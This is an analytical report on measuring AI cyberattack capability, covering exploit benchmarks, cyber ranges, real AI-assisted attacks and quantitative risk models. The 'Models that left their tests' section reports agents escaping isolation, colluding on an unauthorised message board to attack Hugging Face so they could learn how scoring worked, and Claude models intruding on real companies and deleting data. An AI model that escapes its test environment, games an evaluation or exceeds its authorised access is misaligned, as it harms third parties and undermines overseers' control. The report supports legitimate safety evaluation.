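Scoring is difficult because a model may get the secret some other way, so an AI judge checks that it used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, the model under test is also the judge, although experts have checked the judging method against a set of past runs. OpenAI now keeps the test environment offline throughout, after its agents broke into Hugging Face while taking this benchmark during the July incident.

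Anthropic's Firefox 147 test has produced the score that looks most alarming. The model gets 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret file. Anthropic starts the model five times from each group, for a total of 250 attempts. In April, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, and that Mythos Preview had then produced 181 working exploits. By September, Mythos 5.1 had succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, or 98%.

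Mythos 5.1's 98% result doesn't mean it can exploit 98% of Firefox flaws, because the task includes choosing a promising crash from several, and a model can use the same flaw again and again. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile commentary from flyingpenguin, cites a breakdown in Anthropic's April system card. Without the two easiest flaws, Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Anthropic's September account has no such breakdown for Mythos 5.1. The commentary also objects that the test doesn't represent Firefox itself, because it omits the browser's sandbox and other protections. Both objections are fair. The jump from two successes to 181 is real progress, but it may reflect skill at exploiting a few suitable flaws.

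### Searching without a hint

Other tests require the model to do more of the searching itself, or to work without the source code.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz (Anthropic) | Patched open-source programs and a place to feed them input, with no clue about the flaw | Five grades, from a crash to control of the program | Mythos 5.1 scored above zero in 78.7% of trials and reached the top grade on 17 of about 830 targets |
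| SEC-Bench Pro | Large JavaScript engines containing 183 confirmed flaws | An input that triggers the right flaw | Astra 85.4%, Sol 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs without source code | Meeting all six objectives for a program | Astra 88.0% on the first attempt, 99.2% within four |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Source code for 22 targets, nearly all with zero-days | Retrieving a protected string | Astra 10, Sol 1 |
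| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Current commercial software and hardware, with nothing planted | A stated security goal, such as altering protected data | Astra 86 of 226, Sol 34 |

In the OSS-Fuzz tests, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all found at least a crash in about four-fifths of trials, so on this measure Mythos 5.1, the newest model, is no better at finding flaws. It is better at exploiting them, with top scores on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. Those 17 are only about 2% of the targets, and for most programs in the test Mythos 5.1 can find a crash but can't take control.

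SRE-Bench measures reverse engineering, the skill of working out how a program behaves from its compiled form. Attackers often need this skill because they rarely have a company's source code. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, on the grounds that searching compiled programs is more common among attackers. Some of the programs in SRE-Bench are firmware, the software built into devices, so of all these tests it comes closest to measuring what attackers would need to target the water utility's pumps. But damaging a pump takes much more than understanding its controller's software. The sample is also narrower than its 262 programs suggest, since they are all variants of 19 originals.

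In Sandbox Bench, Astra broke four of the five programs that run code, one of the three that control outgoing traffic, and five of the 14 that read files. OpenAI based the targets on software it uses internally, to find out where its first layer of defence is weak.

FrontierCyber comes closest to what a real attacker would face, because a challenge may have no solution. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven in the top group, "elite". Since Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, human expectations are evidently a poor guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model. This is a concern for thresholds based on human skill, such as METR's eight-hour example.

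Irregular also runs 22 short exercises on separate skills. Astra succeeded every time at exploiting flaws and at simulated network attacks, but only 52% of the time at evading detection, which attackers must also do to stay inside a monitored network. Sol had evaded detection 51% of the time, so evasion barely improved on this test over a generation in which exploit-writing improved rapidly.

### Google DeepMind's skills benchmark

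Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) had pointed to the same gap, arguing that existing tests often overlooked evasion and persistence (keeping access to a network over a long period). To decide what to test, it used more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks to describe seven typical attack chains, then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. A model changes little by helping with an easy stage, but it may make the whole attack practical if it removes a bottleneck.

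They then built a benchmark of 50 challenges covering the whole attack chain, from gathering information to writing malware. They concluded that the models of early 2025 were unlikely, by themselves, to give attackers breakthrough abilities. That conclusion is long out of date, but the method is still useful because it gives a reason for choosing each test. It also suits Google's threshold better than a list of browser flaws would, since the threshold depends on how much a model helps with an attack as a whole. But a benchmark can only show that a model has a skill that attackers find scarce, not how much uplift they would get from it.

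### Real flaws in widely used software

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws credited to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had found 22 with Opus 4.6 over two weeks in February, 14 of them high-severity, according to PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found*. The newer model accounts for only part of the twelvefold increase, because Mozilla had also become much better at directing models and filtering their reports. The 271 flaws also do not amount to 271 exploits. Many browser flaws are useless to an attacker on their own, and a complete break-in usually requires several together.

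Other software makers also disclosed far more flaws than before. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counts about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

In a review also from June, Epoch AI examined whether claims about Mythos were exaggerated and reached different conclusions for finding flaws and for exploiting them. For exploit-writing, it combined the benchmark scores into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of that trend. People who had seen little difference between the two models were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

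Epoch AI was less sure that Anthropic's model was better at finding flaws. Anthropic had offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million of free use, so the surge in disclosures might come from more searching rather than a more capable model. A start-up called AISLE also reported that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising an already publicised flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large body of code, which weakens this evidence.

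The best evidence for the sceptics comes from a test on curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of products. Experts had already audited curl heavily, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

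A case from the autumn, by contrast, shows that one round of AI scanning can leave hundreds of flaws for the next to find. The maintainer of radare2, a program for reverse engineering, describes it in *Myths in R2Land*, written as pancake (2026). He had already fixed everything that OpenAI's scanning service found when he signed up for Anthropic's scanner. He then received 372 reports, each with steps to reproduce the problem, and found no false positives among them. Radare2 probably had many more flaws left to find than curl, because it has more than a million lines of code and is largely one person's hobby. The model was also likely a later one than curl's maintainers had used, and he thinks that his own instructions and Anthropic's scanning software helped.

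Epoch AI's distinction has held up fairly well. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz results from September fit it, since they show exploit-writing still improving and flaw-finding flat. This pattern may be changing, because Anthropic says its newest model, Mythos 5.2, is better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Why a real zero-day is better evidence

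OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to zero-day exploits in real, hardened systems. ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Firefox 147 can't test this directly, because their flaws are old and the model is given at least part of the answer. Even if a model scores 100%, an evaluator still has to infer that it could find and exploit a new flaw. That inference is unnecessary when a model breaks into the current version of a product through a flaw the product's maker didn't know about, because nobody planted the flaw and the model can't have read about it.

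In OpenAI's expert-led tests on a browser and an operating system, Astra needed 29 hours for its first browser exploit and another 12 to adapt it to the official version. The operating-system exploit took at most 12 hours. A skilled human team might need weeks or months for such work. The times matter almost as much as the successes because they suggest that Astra could repeat the work on many products.

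Real discoveries are also limited as evidence, because people tend to publicise only the successes. Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, but there is no count of the ones it missed, and a company that tries a hundred products can announce only the three where it succeeded. FrontierCyber largely avoids this problem because Irregular used a fixed list of challenges and reported the failures too. Flaws also vary greatly in severity. One of Astra's zero-days in that test let a phone app that could already read text messages change or delete them. Another gave control of a database server to anyone who could reach it over the network, and only this one would be much use against a utility.

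The two companies also draw different conclusions from such evidence. For OpenAI, zero-day exploits can be enough to make a model Critical. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, although even the weaker Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days. Anthropic writes that it has "yet to see novel offensive capability". Its upper tier requires complete, autonomous operations as well as novelty and persistence, so exploits alone wouldn't qualify a model. A new exploit made with familiar methods apparently doesn't count as novel, although Anthropic doesn't say what would.

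### What a maxed-out test can still tell

Several of these tests are now saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that a more capable model couldn't score noticeably higher. This can happen well below 100% if some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym, an older benchmark, were too vague for any model to know which flaw to trigger.

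A saturated test still shows a minimum level of skill. Astra can almost certainly exploit many known browser flaws, whatever role memory plays. A saturated test can also show how cheap a skill has become. On SRE-Bench, Astra beat Sol with about a quarter as much output, and more people can afford an attack that costs a quarter as much. The old tests also remain informative for weaker models. If a freely downloadable model reached Astra's scores, anyone could have that skill, and no company could block their requests. Axios reported in June that some open models were already finding flaws about as well as Mythos.

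A saturated test can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, because the score is the same whether the model's ability is just enough to max out the test or far greater.

OpenAI also describes its scores as a lower bound, because better instructions or longer runs might bring out more ability. This is reasonable for new flaws, but on ExploitBench memory inflates the score. The published scores can therefore understate what a determined attacker could get from the model and overstate its skill on unfamiliar software. OpenAI seems cautious about how far to rely on the tests. The headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describe biological tests as "used to assess" a capability level, but cyber tests as "used to inform the assessment" of one.

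### Which threshold clauses the tests cover

The tests cover the exploitation of known flaws well and increasingly cover zero-days, but they don't cover what follows a break-in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports tests of whole attacks on a simulated network with no planted way in.

| Threshold clause | Closest single-skill tests | What they leave untested |
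|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High: find and exploit operationally relevant flaws | CVE-Bench, ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SEC-Bench Pro | Whether the flaws are ones that attackers would choose |
| OpenAI High: automate complete operations against reasonably hardened targets | None | Moving through a network, stealing data, avoiding defenders |
| OpenAI Critical: zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems | Expert-led browser and operating-system tests, FrontierCyber, Sandbox Bench | How many systems are "many"; industrial control systems |
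| OpenAI Critical: new attack strategies from start to finish | None | The whole clause |
| Google: uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Google DeepMind's 50 challenges | Gains over attackers without AI, number of attacks, damage |
| Anthropic Tier 1: meaningful help with known techniques | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 | How much human attackers gain in practice |
| Anthropic Tier 2: complete autonomous operations with novel capability and adaptive persistence | OSS-Fuzz, for unguided exploit-writing only | Complete operations, persistence, a standard for "novel" |

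## Complete attacks in test networks and on real systems

The single-skill tests end at the break-in, so evaluators build test networks, called cyber ranges, to find out whether a model can carry an attack through to its goal. Real attacks since late 2025 also provide evidence. Spies and criminals carried out some of them, and models that went outside their test environments carried out others.

### How a range works

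The AI Security Institute built several of the best-known ranges. Its experts arrange simulated machines, services and flaws into a chain of steps, which usually starts after the break-in. In the billing-office example, the model would begin on the clerk's computer and have to reach the customer records. The model gets a goal and works alone until it succeeds or uses up its budget.

Evaluators set the budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They record how many steps each run completes and how many runs reach the end. The two measures can differ widely because failing one step blocks all the later ones, so a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that, unlike real ones, are equally hard and independent. A model that gets through each step 96.3% of the time would finish the attack in about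 30% of runs (0.963³²), and one that gets through each step 98.4% of the time would finish in about 60%.

### Two ranges without defenders

The institute's 32-step exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on one company's office network, from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 steps in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 in February 2026. Larger budgets helped every generation of models. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off at 100 million tokens. An attacker needs no special skill to buy more tokens.

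In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Until then, the best single run by any model in the institute's comparison had reached 22 steps.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three. With a sample this small, the newer version of Mythos Preview would beat the older one by at least the observed margin nearly one time in five, even if the two were equally good.

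The institute's other early range, "Cooling Tower", provides stronger evidence of improvement. It is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. No model had completed it before the newer Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten attempts.

Of these tests, Cooling Tower is the closest to an attack on the water utility's pumps, but it covers only a small part of what an attacker would have to do there. It has one site, and the model starts with access to the network. Nobody defends the network, so no operator can notice that something is wrong and switch to manual control. The test also doesn't simulate anything outside the plant, such as a water tower that keeps the taps running. A model that completes it has shown that it can reach industrial controls when nobody interferes, but not that it could keep a real plant out of service.

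The institute was similarly careful about The Last Ones, concluding in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. In July it wrote that its ranges still had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alarms.

### A range with no planted route

The institute's next major test, Zero Energy, addressed some of these weaknesses. It simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range follows many standard defensive practices and has automated security controls. The builders left out the deliberate weak path that earlier ranges had, so they didn't know in advance whether there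 was a way through.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved the test in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
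| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had expected the range to last much longer. The institute warns that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, so the gap between Sol and Astra may be smaller than it appears in the table.

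Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty. A bigger limitation is that all twelve runs were on the same network. They show that the model can reliably beat Zero Energy, but a second network built to the same standard might have no usable route.

The institute also set up the range incorrectly, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could break in from outside. The next version will test the two starting points separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no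 cloud systems or real users, so a model has less to search but lacks many of the ways in that a real company would offer.

The institute was most impressed that the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. It concluded that both models could devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

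That is the second route to OpenAI's Critical level, the one for complete operations. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical when it launched the model in November. The evidence published in September for the first Astra was weak on this route, and Zero Energy supplies much of what was missing.

The test doesn't fill the whole gap, because nobody was monitoring the network. A fully hardened target would also have people who can lock an account or disconnect a machine when they see something odd. A security team would have two working shifts to notice an attack that takes 15 hours. The institute accepts that the test can't show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

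### Other evaluators' ranges

OpenAI reported in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that the model completed most of the company's tests on simulated networks but failed a few, including one that required it to evade software that looks for intruders.

Irregular tested the first Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. Each requires a model to plan a complete operation, adapt it and recover when a step fails. Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Irregular doesn't state how many organisations each scenario simulates or whether anyone defends them, so the 59% is hard to compare with Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy. The lower figure may come from harder networks, smaller budgets or a wider variety of tasks.

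Freely downloadable models are some months behind the leading models. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot with one Anthropic had released in June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, although neither completed the institute's hardest range. Kimi's weights became public in November, five months after Mythos 5 was released.

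| Range | Organisations simulated | Do defenders respond? | Physical effects | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | One | No | None | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | One | No | Simulated industrial controls, with no effects outside the site | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | One | Automated controls only | None | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |
| CyScenarioBench | Not stated | Not stated | None reported | GPT-6 Astra, 59% on average |

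The three British ranges in the table each simulate a single intrusion. Evaluators could test a campaign by giving a model twenty different networks and one budget and counting how many networks it takes over, but none of these tests does that. Forty attacks at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy would come to about $6,700, which suggests that money would not be the obstacle.

### Models that left their tests

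In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without a human attacker directing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

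The seven hundred agents had only one outside victim, so the break-in was a single intrusion rather than a campaign. It shows that many agents can cooperate on an attack without a person organising them, which none of the ranges above was designed to test. If the same agents had divided forty targets among themselves, poor coordination might not have been what stopped them.

The break-in led Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during these runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first review had missed. It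 then widened the review to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

- **Opus 4.6 (an early version), January 2026:** The model got into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- **Opus 4.7:** In four separate runs, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data and deleted records.
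- **Mythos 5:** The attack reached 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's database.
- **An internal research model:** It scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application, but stopped when it realised that the company was real.

In each incident, one copy of Claude worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run. The Mythos 5 attack spread furthest, reaching 15 systems, none of which the model had selected. The model had no information that the security company existed. Accidental victims like these can't occur in a cyber range, because its designers decide in advance which machines it contains.

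Still, the incidents were closer to single intrusions than to a campaign. Anthropic describes the model intruding further into a network at only one of the fifteen systems. It considers the loss of data in the Opus 4.7 case the most serious impact of the three incidents it disclosed in July. It hasn't reported that any organisation had to stop providing a service.

Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and pursued their task even when this could cause harm. When Anthropic re-created the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The internal model may have stopped by chance, because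 it usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same attack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to another test, by the AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case the evaluators had connected it on purpose. The institute described the behaviour as sustained and new. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during evaluations that summer.

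An ordinary range can't show whether a model would refrain from attacking a real company, because the evaluators have asked it to attack. Safeguards were switched off, as usual in such tests, but Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it has studied in detail.

### Spies and criminals

Deliberate attackers have caused more trouble, often with weaker models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions in each operation. The group succeeded against a few of its targets. Claude sometimes gave the group false results, such as login details that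 didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery.

This was a campaign by any reasonable definition, and the model did nearly all the work. The damage is harder to measure. Anthropic described stolen information but gave no cost, and no accounts record the value of a state secret to a rival government. Most of the attacks failed, although the spies wanted to get into these organisations. Many of the targets presumably had security teams, and Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy may not carry over to them. However, Astra is about a year newer than the Claude model the spies used, so the failures can't be attributed entirely to the targets' defences.

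The attacks on Mexican government bodies a few months later also amounted to a campaign and, unlike the earlier one, included a failed attempt to reach industrial equipment.

By the autumn of 2026, attackers could get such a system ready-made. ARTEX, a free program, turns a plain-language goal into a series of attack steps and passes them to whichever AI model the user connects. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies were already circulating. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers have used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

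Figures are available for two ARTEX campaigns. In one, financially motivated attackers targeting South Korean financial institutions took personal information on about 67,000 people. That is a serious breach, but losses would have to average almost $15,000 per person to reach the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53.

The second campaign involved customers of a cloud backup service, and its size is uncertain. The FBI stated in its alert of 13 November that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. According to the version of the alert that JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) published six days later, the attackers only attempted to sign in to them. The later wording is safer to rely on, and it means the campaign might have been a single successful intrusion followed by 2,250 failed sign-ins. If the attackers did get into all the accounts, this would be one of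 the broadest AI-assisted campaigns on record.

The European Commission, a more prominent victim, detected an attack on 22 October that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cites a Politico report that EU investigators had identified the tool as ARTEX. The Commission has found no sign of a broad breach of staff data and knows of no ransom demand. It took several services offline as a precaution, so at least some of the disruption came from the response. This single intrusion caused more disruption than most, but no region depends on the Commission's personnel systems for water or power.

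Such attacks seem to have increased quickly. In late September, Martin noted that attacks had not yet risen on a scale comparable to the record number of software patches. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency gave no count, so the size of the increase is unknown.

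On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) warned that ARTEX was one example of a broader shift. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for what most people call AI. The announcement reported campaigns since October "across multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement". These don't necessarily belong at the top of the scale, because an attack on a power company's email would also count and the announcement doesn't describe a lost service. Britain's NCSC still treats the larger danger as a forecast. In its *Cyber chief*, the agency's head expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

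| Case | Who directed it | Reach | Known damage | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | State-backed group | About 30 targets, a small number breached | Stolen information, no cost given | Campaign |
| Mexican government bodies, 2025–26 | One unknown attacker | Several organisations | Intrusions, with a failed attempt on industrial equipment | Campaign |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody; about 700 agents took part | One outside company | Access to production systems | Single intrusion |
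| Four Claude incidents, 2026 | Nobody; one copy at a time | A few organisations, plus systems reached by accident | Stolen credentials and data, deleted records | Single intrusions |
| ARTEX in South Korea, 2026 | Criminals | Several financial institutions | Data on about 67,000 people | Campaign |
| European Commission, October 2026 | Unknown | One organisation | Staff services disrupted for more than ten days | Single intrusion |

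### Capability and damage

The most capable models did some of the least damage. Mythos 5 belongs to a line of models that can find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems, yet the incident involving it ended with access to one company's database. Anthropic reports that the Claude models in the July incidents used only basic techniques. They were looking for a hidden string in a puzzle, so ransom, sabotage or a second victim would not have helped them. The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face used an unknown flaw to escape their test, but they were also looking for something that was useful only within the test.

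The ARTEX attackers had nearly the opposite combination. The FBI found that most of them connected it to cheap Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, which are far from the strongest available. The NCSC saw no sign that the attacks exploited new kinds of weakness or needed capabilities that a typical attacker would lack. Only the speed, cost and thoroughness of the search had changed. ARTEX users nevertheless took the data of tens of thousands of people, because many attackers were using it and they wanted the data. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, and there are probably others behind firewalls.

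A cyber range removes most of these differences. Every model tested in it is given the same goal, and the score doesn't depend on how many people would use the model for crime. Astra's results on Zero Energy are much better evidence of skill than anything ARTEX has done, but they don't indicate how many attacks to expect.

The real cases also provide the only evidence on detection, and it is mixed. The NCSC describes ARTEX and similar tools as noisy and easy to detect, although it warns that later ones may be stealthier. This fits Irregular's finding that Astra evaded detection in only about half of its exercises. But an attack that is easy to detect can still succeed if nobody is looking for it. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that Claude had got into, neither of the two it reached had noticed.

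Two organisations are too few to generalise from, and they weren't typical. A model that scans thousands of addresses and gets into one has in effect selected a badly protected victim. A range without defenders may therefore be more realistic than it looks for opportunistic attacks of this kind. It is much less realistic for an attack on a particular power company, where the attackers can't move on to an easier target when someone locks them out. None of these cases tested what happens after attackers reach the machinery. The one attempt on industrial equipment, in Mexico, never got past the login page, and the only model known to have completed Cooling Tower did so with no operators to restore the plant to normal.

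## From a test result to harm on the scale of infrastructure

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run, but nobody was watching that network and it had no pumps. To conclude from a result like this that a model could leave a region without water, a developer has to accept five premises:

1. The model passes the test.
2. It would do as well on live systems that people defend.
3. Attackers would get the model and use it.
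4. Their access would reach operational technology, or many victims at once.
5. The effect would outlast the operators' repairs.

Plenty of evidence shows that current models pass the tests, but the evidence that they can attack defended systems is mixed. Models have broken into live systems at several organisations, but the state-backed group that used Claude for espionage failed against most of its roughly thirty targets, and Astra evaded detection in only about half of Irregular's exercises.

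Attackers use AI models, but so far mostly cheap ones. The strongest models are still behind safeguards, but since November anyone has been able to download a model that roughly matched Mythos 5 on several test networks.

Most of the evidence on operational technology comes from attacks not known to have involved AI. In Minnesota, attackers reached the controls of more than thirty water systems in two days. The closest a model is known to have come to such controls in a real attack is the login page in Mexico.

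There is almost no evidence that the effect would last. Ukrainian engineers restored power within six hours, and Braham's water tower kept the taps running. Jaguar Land Rover's factories stood idle for about five weeks, but a carmaker can keep its production lines closed while it rebuilds its computers. A water company would try to run its pumps by hand.

### What a better score changes

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers use a model against a regional water company. The model gets into the office network in 60% of attempts. When it gets in, it avoids the defenders 30% of the time. When it avoids them, it gains control of enough pumps to cut off the region 20% of the time. When it does that, the operators fail to restore the supply within two weeks 10% of the time. The chance that one attempt causes a two-week outage is:

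0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0036, or 0.36%

That is about one attempt in 280. If a new model gets into the office network 90% of the time, the chance rises by half, to 0.54%. The better score matters, but even a perfect score would raise the chance only to 0.6%. Doubling the chance that the damage outlasts repair, from 10% to 20%, would instead raise the original chance to 0.72%, and no published test would detect the change.

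A low chance of success per attempt can add up to a high chance that at least one attempt succeeds. In this example, the number of attempts depends on how many attackers get the model and decide to use it. If they make a hundred independent attempts at 0.36% each, the chance of at least one success is about 30% (1 − 0.9964¹⁰⁰). The better model raises it to about 42%.

Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because utilities share equipment and defences. Suppose the 10% at the last step means there is a 10% chance that all the pumps have a weakness that lets software wreck them, and a 90% chance that none does. Each attempt still has a 0.36% chance of success, but the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts falls from 30% to about 10%. But if the weakness exists, three or four of the hundred attempts should succeed. Shared equipment therefore makes a disaster less likely but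 larger, and neighbouring utilities might then have no water to send.

Attackers and defenders also learn. If the attackers' chance of success per attempt doubles after the first fifty attempts, the overall chance rises from 30% to about 42%. If defenders find a fix after twenty attempts and install it everywhere, the overall chance falls to about 7%. The 30% figure is therefore a poor forecast even if all four invented probabilities are right.

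The probabilities within one attempt are linked too. A company that is easy to break into is probably also bad at noticing intruders, so an evaluator can't measure each step on a different network and multiply the results. The 30% chance of avoiding defenders has to apply to the companies that the model gets into.

### Putting numbers on nine kinds of attack

The most detailed published attempt to connect test scores with losses comes from the research organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, analysed nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each, they estimated the expected annual loss:

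number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help, using police, industry and press data. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had unrestricted use of a model that could solve certain tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid rewards for. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided the attack into steps and asked for the probability of each step given success in the one before. They combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence comes in. Jackson and colleagues recommend the same tool for setting cyber thresholds and use phishing as an example.

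No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the estimates rest on judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

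Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the best AI models of late 2025, and rose much further with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated losses fell at first, because small decreases in several factors multiplied into a large decrease. Part of that fall was probably an artefact, because Claude's ranges were often narrower than the baseline's and cut off the most expensive outcomes.

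In the ransomware scenario, where Murray and colleagues could compare human experts' estimates with Claude's, the experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as high. The two nearly agreed on probabilities, but Claude's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If Claude's other eight estimates have the same bias, they are too low.

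Translating a score into an ability was also rough. The best model on BountyBench had found five flaws, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Murray and colleagues added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, before the ranks added up to more than 113. The result was 14, so the estimators had to assume that the model could solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

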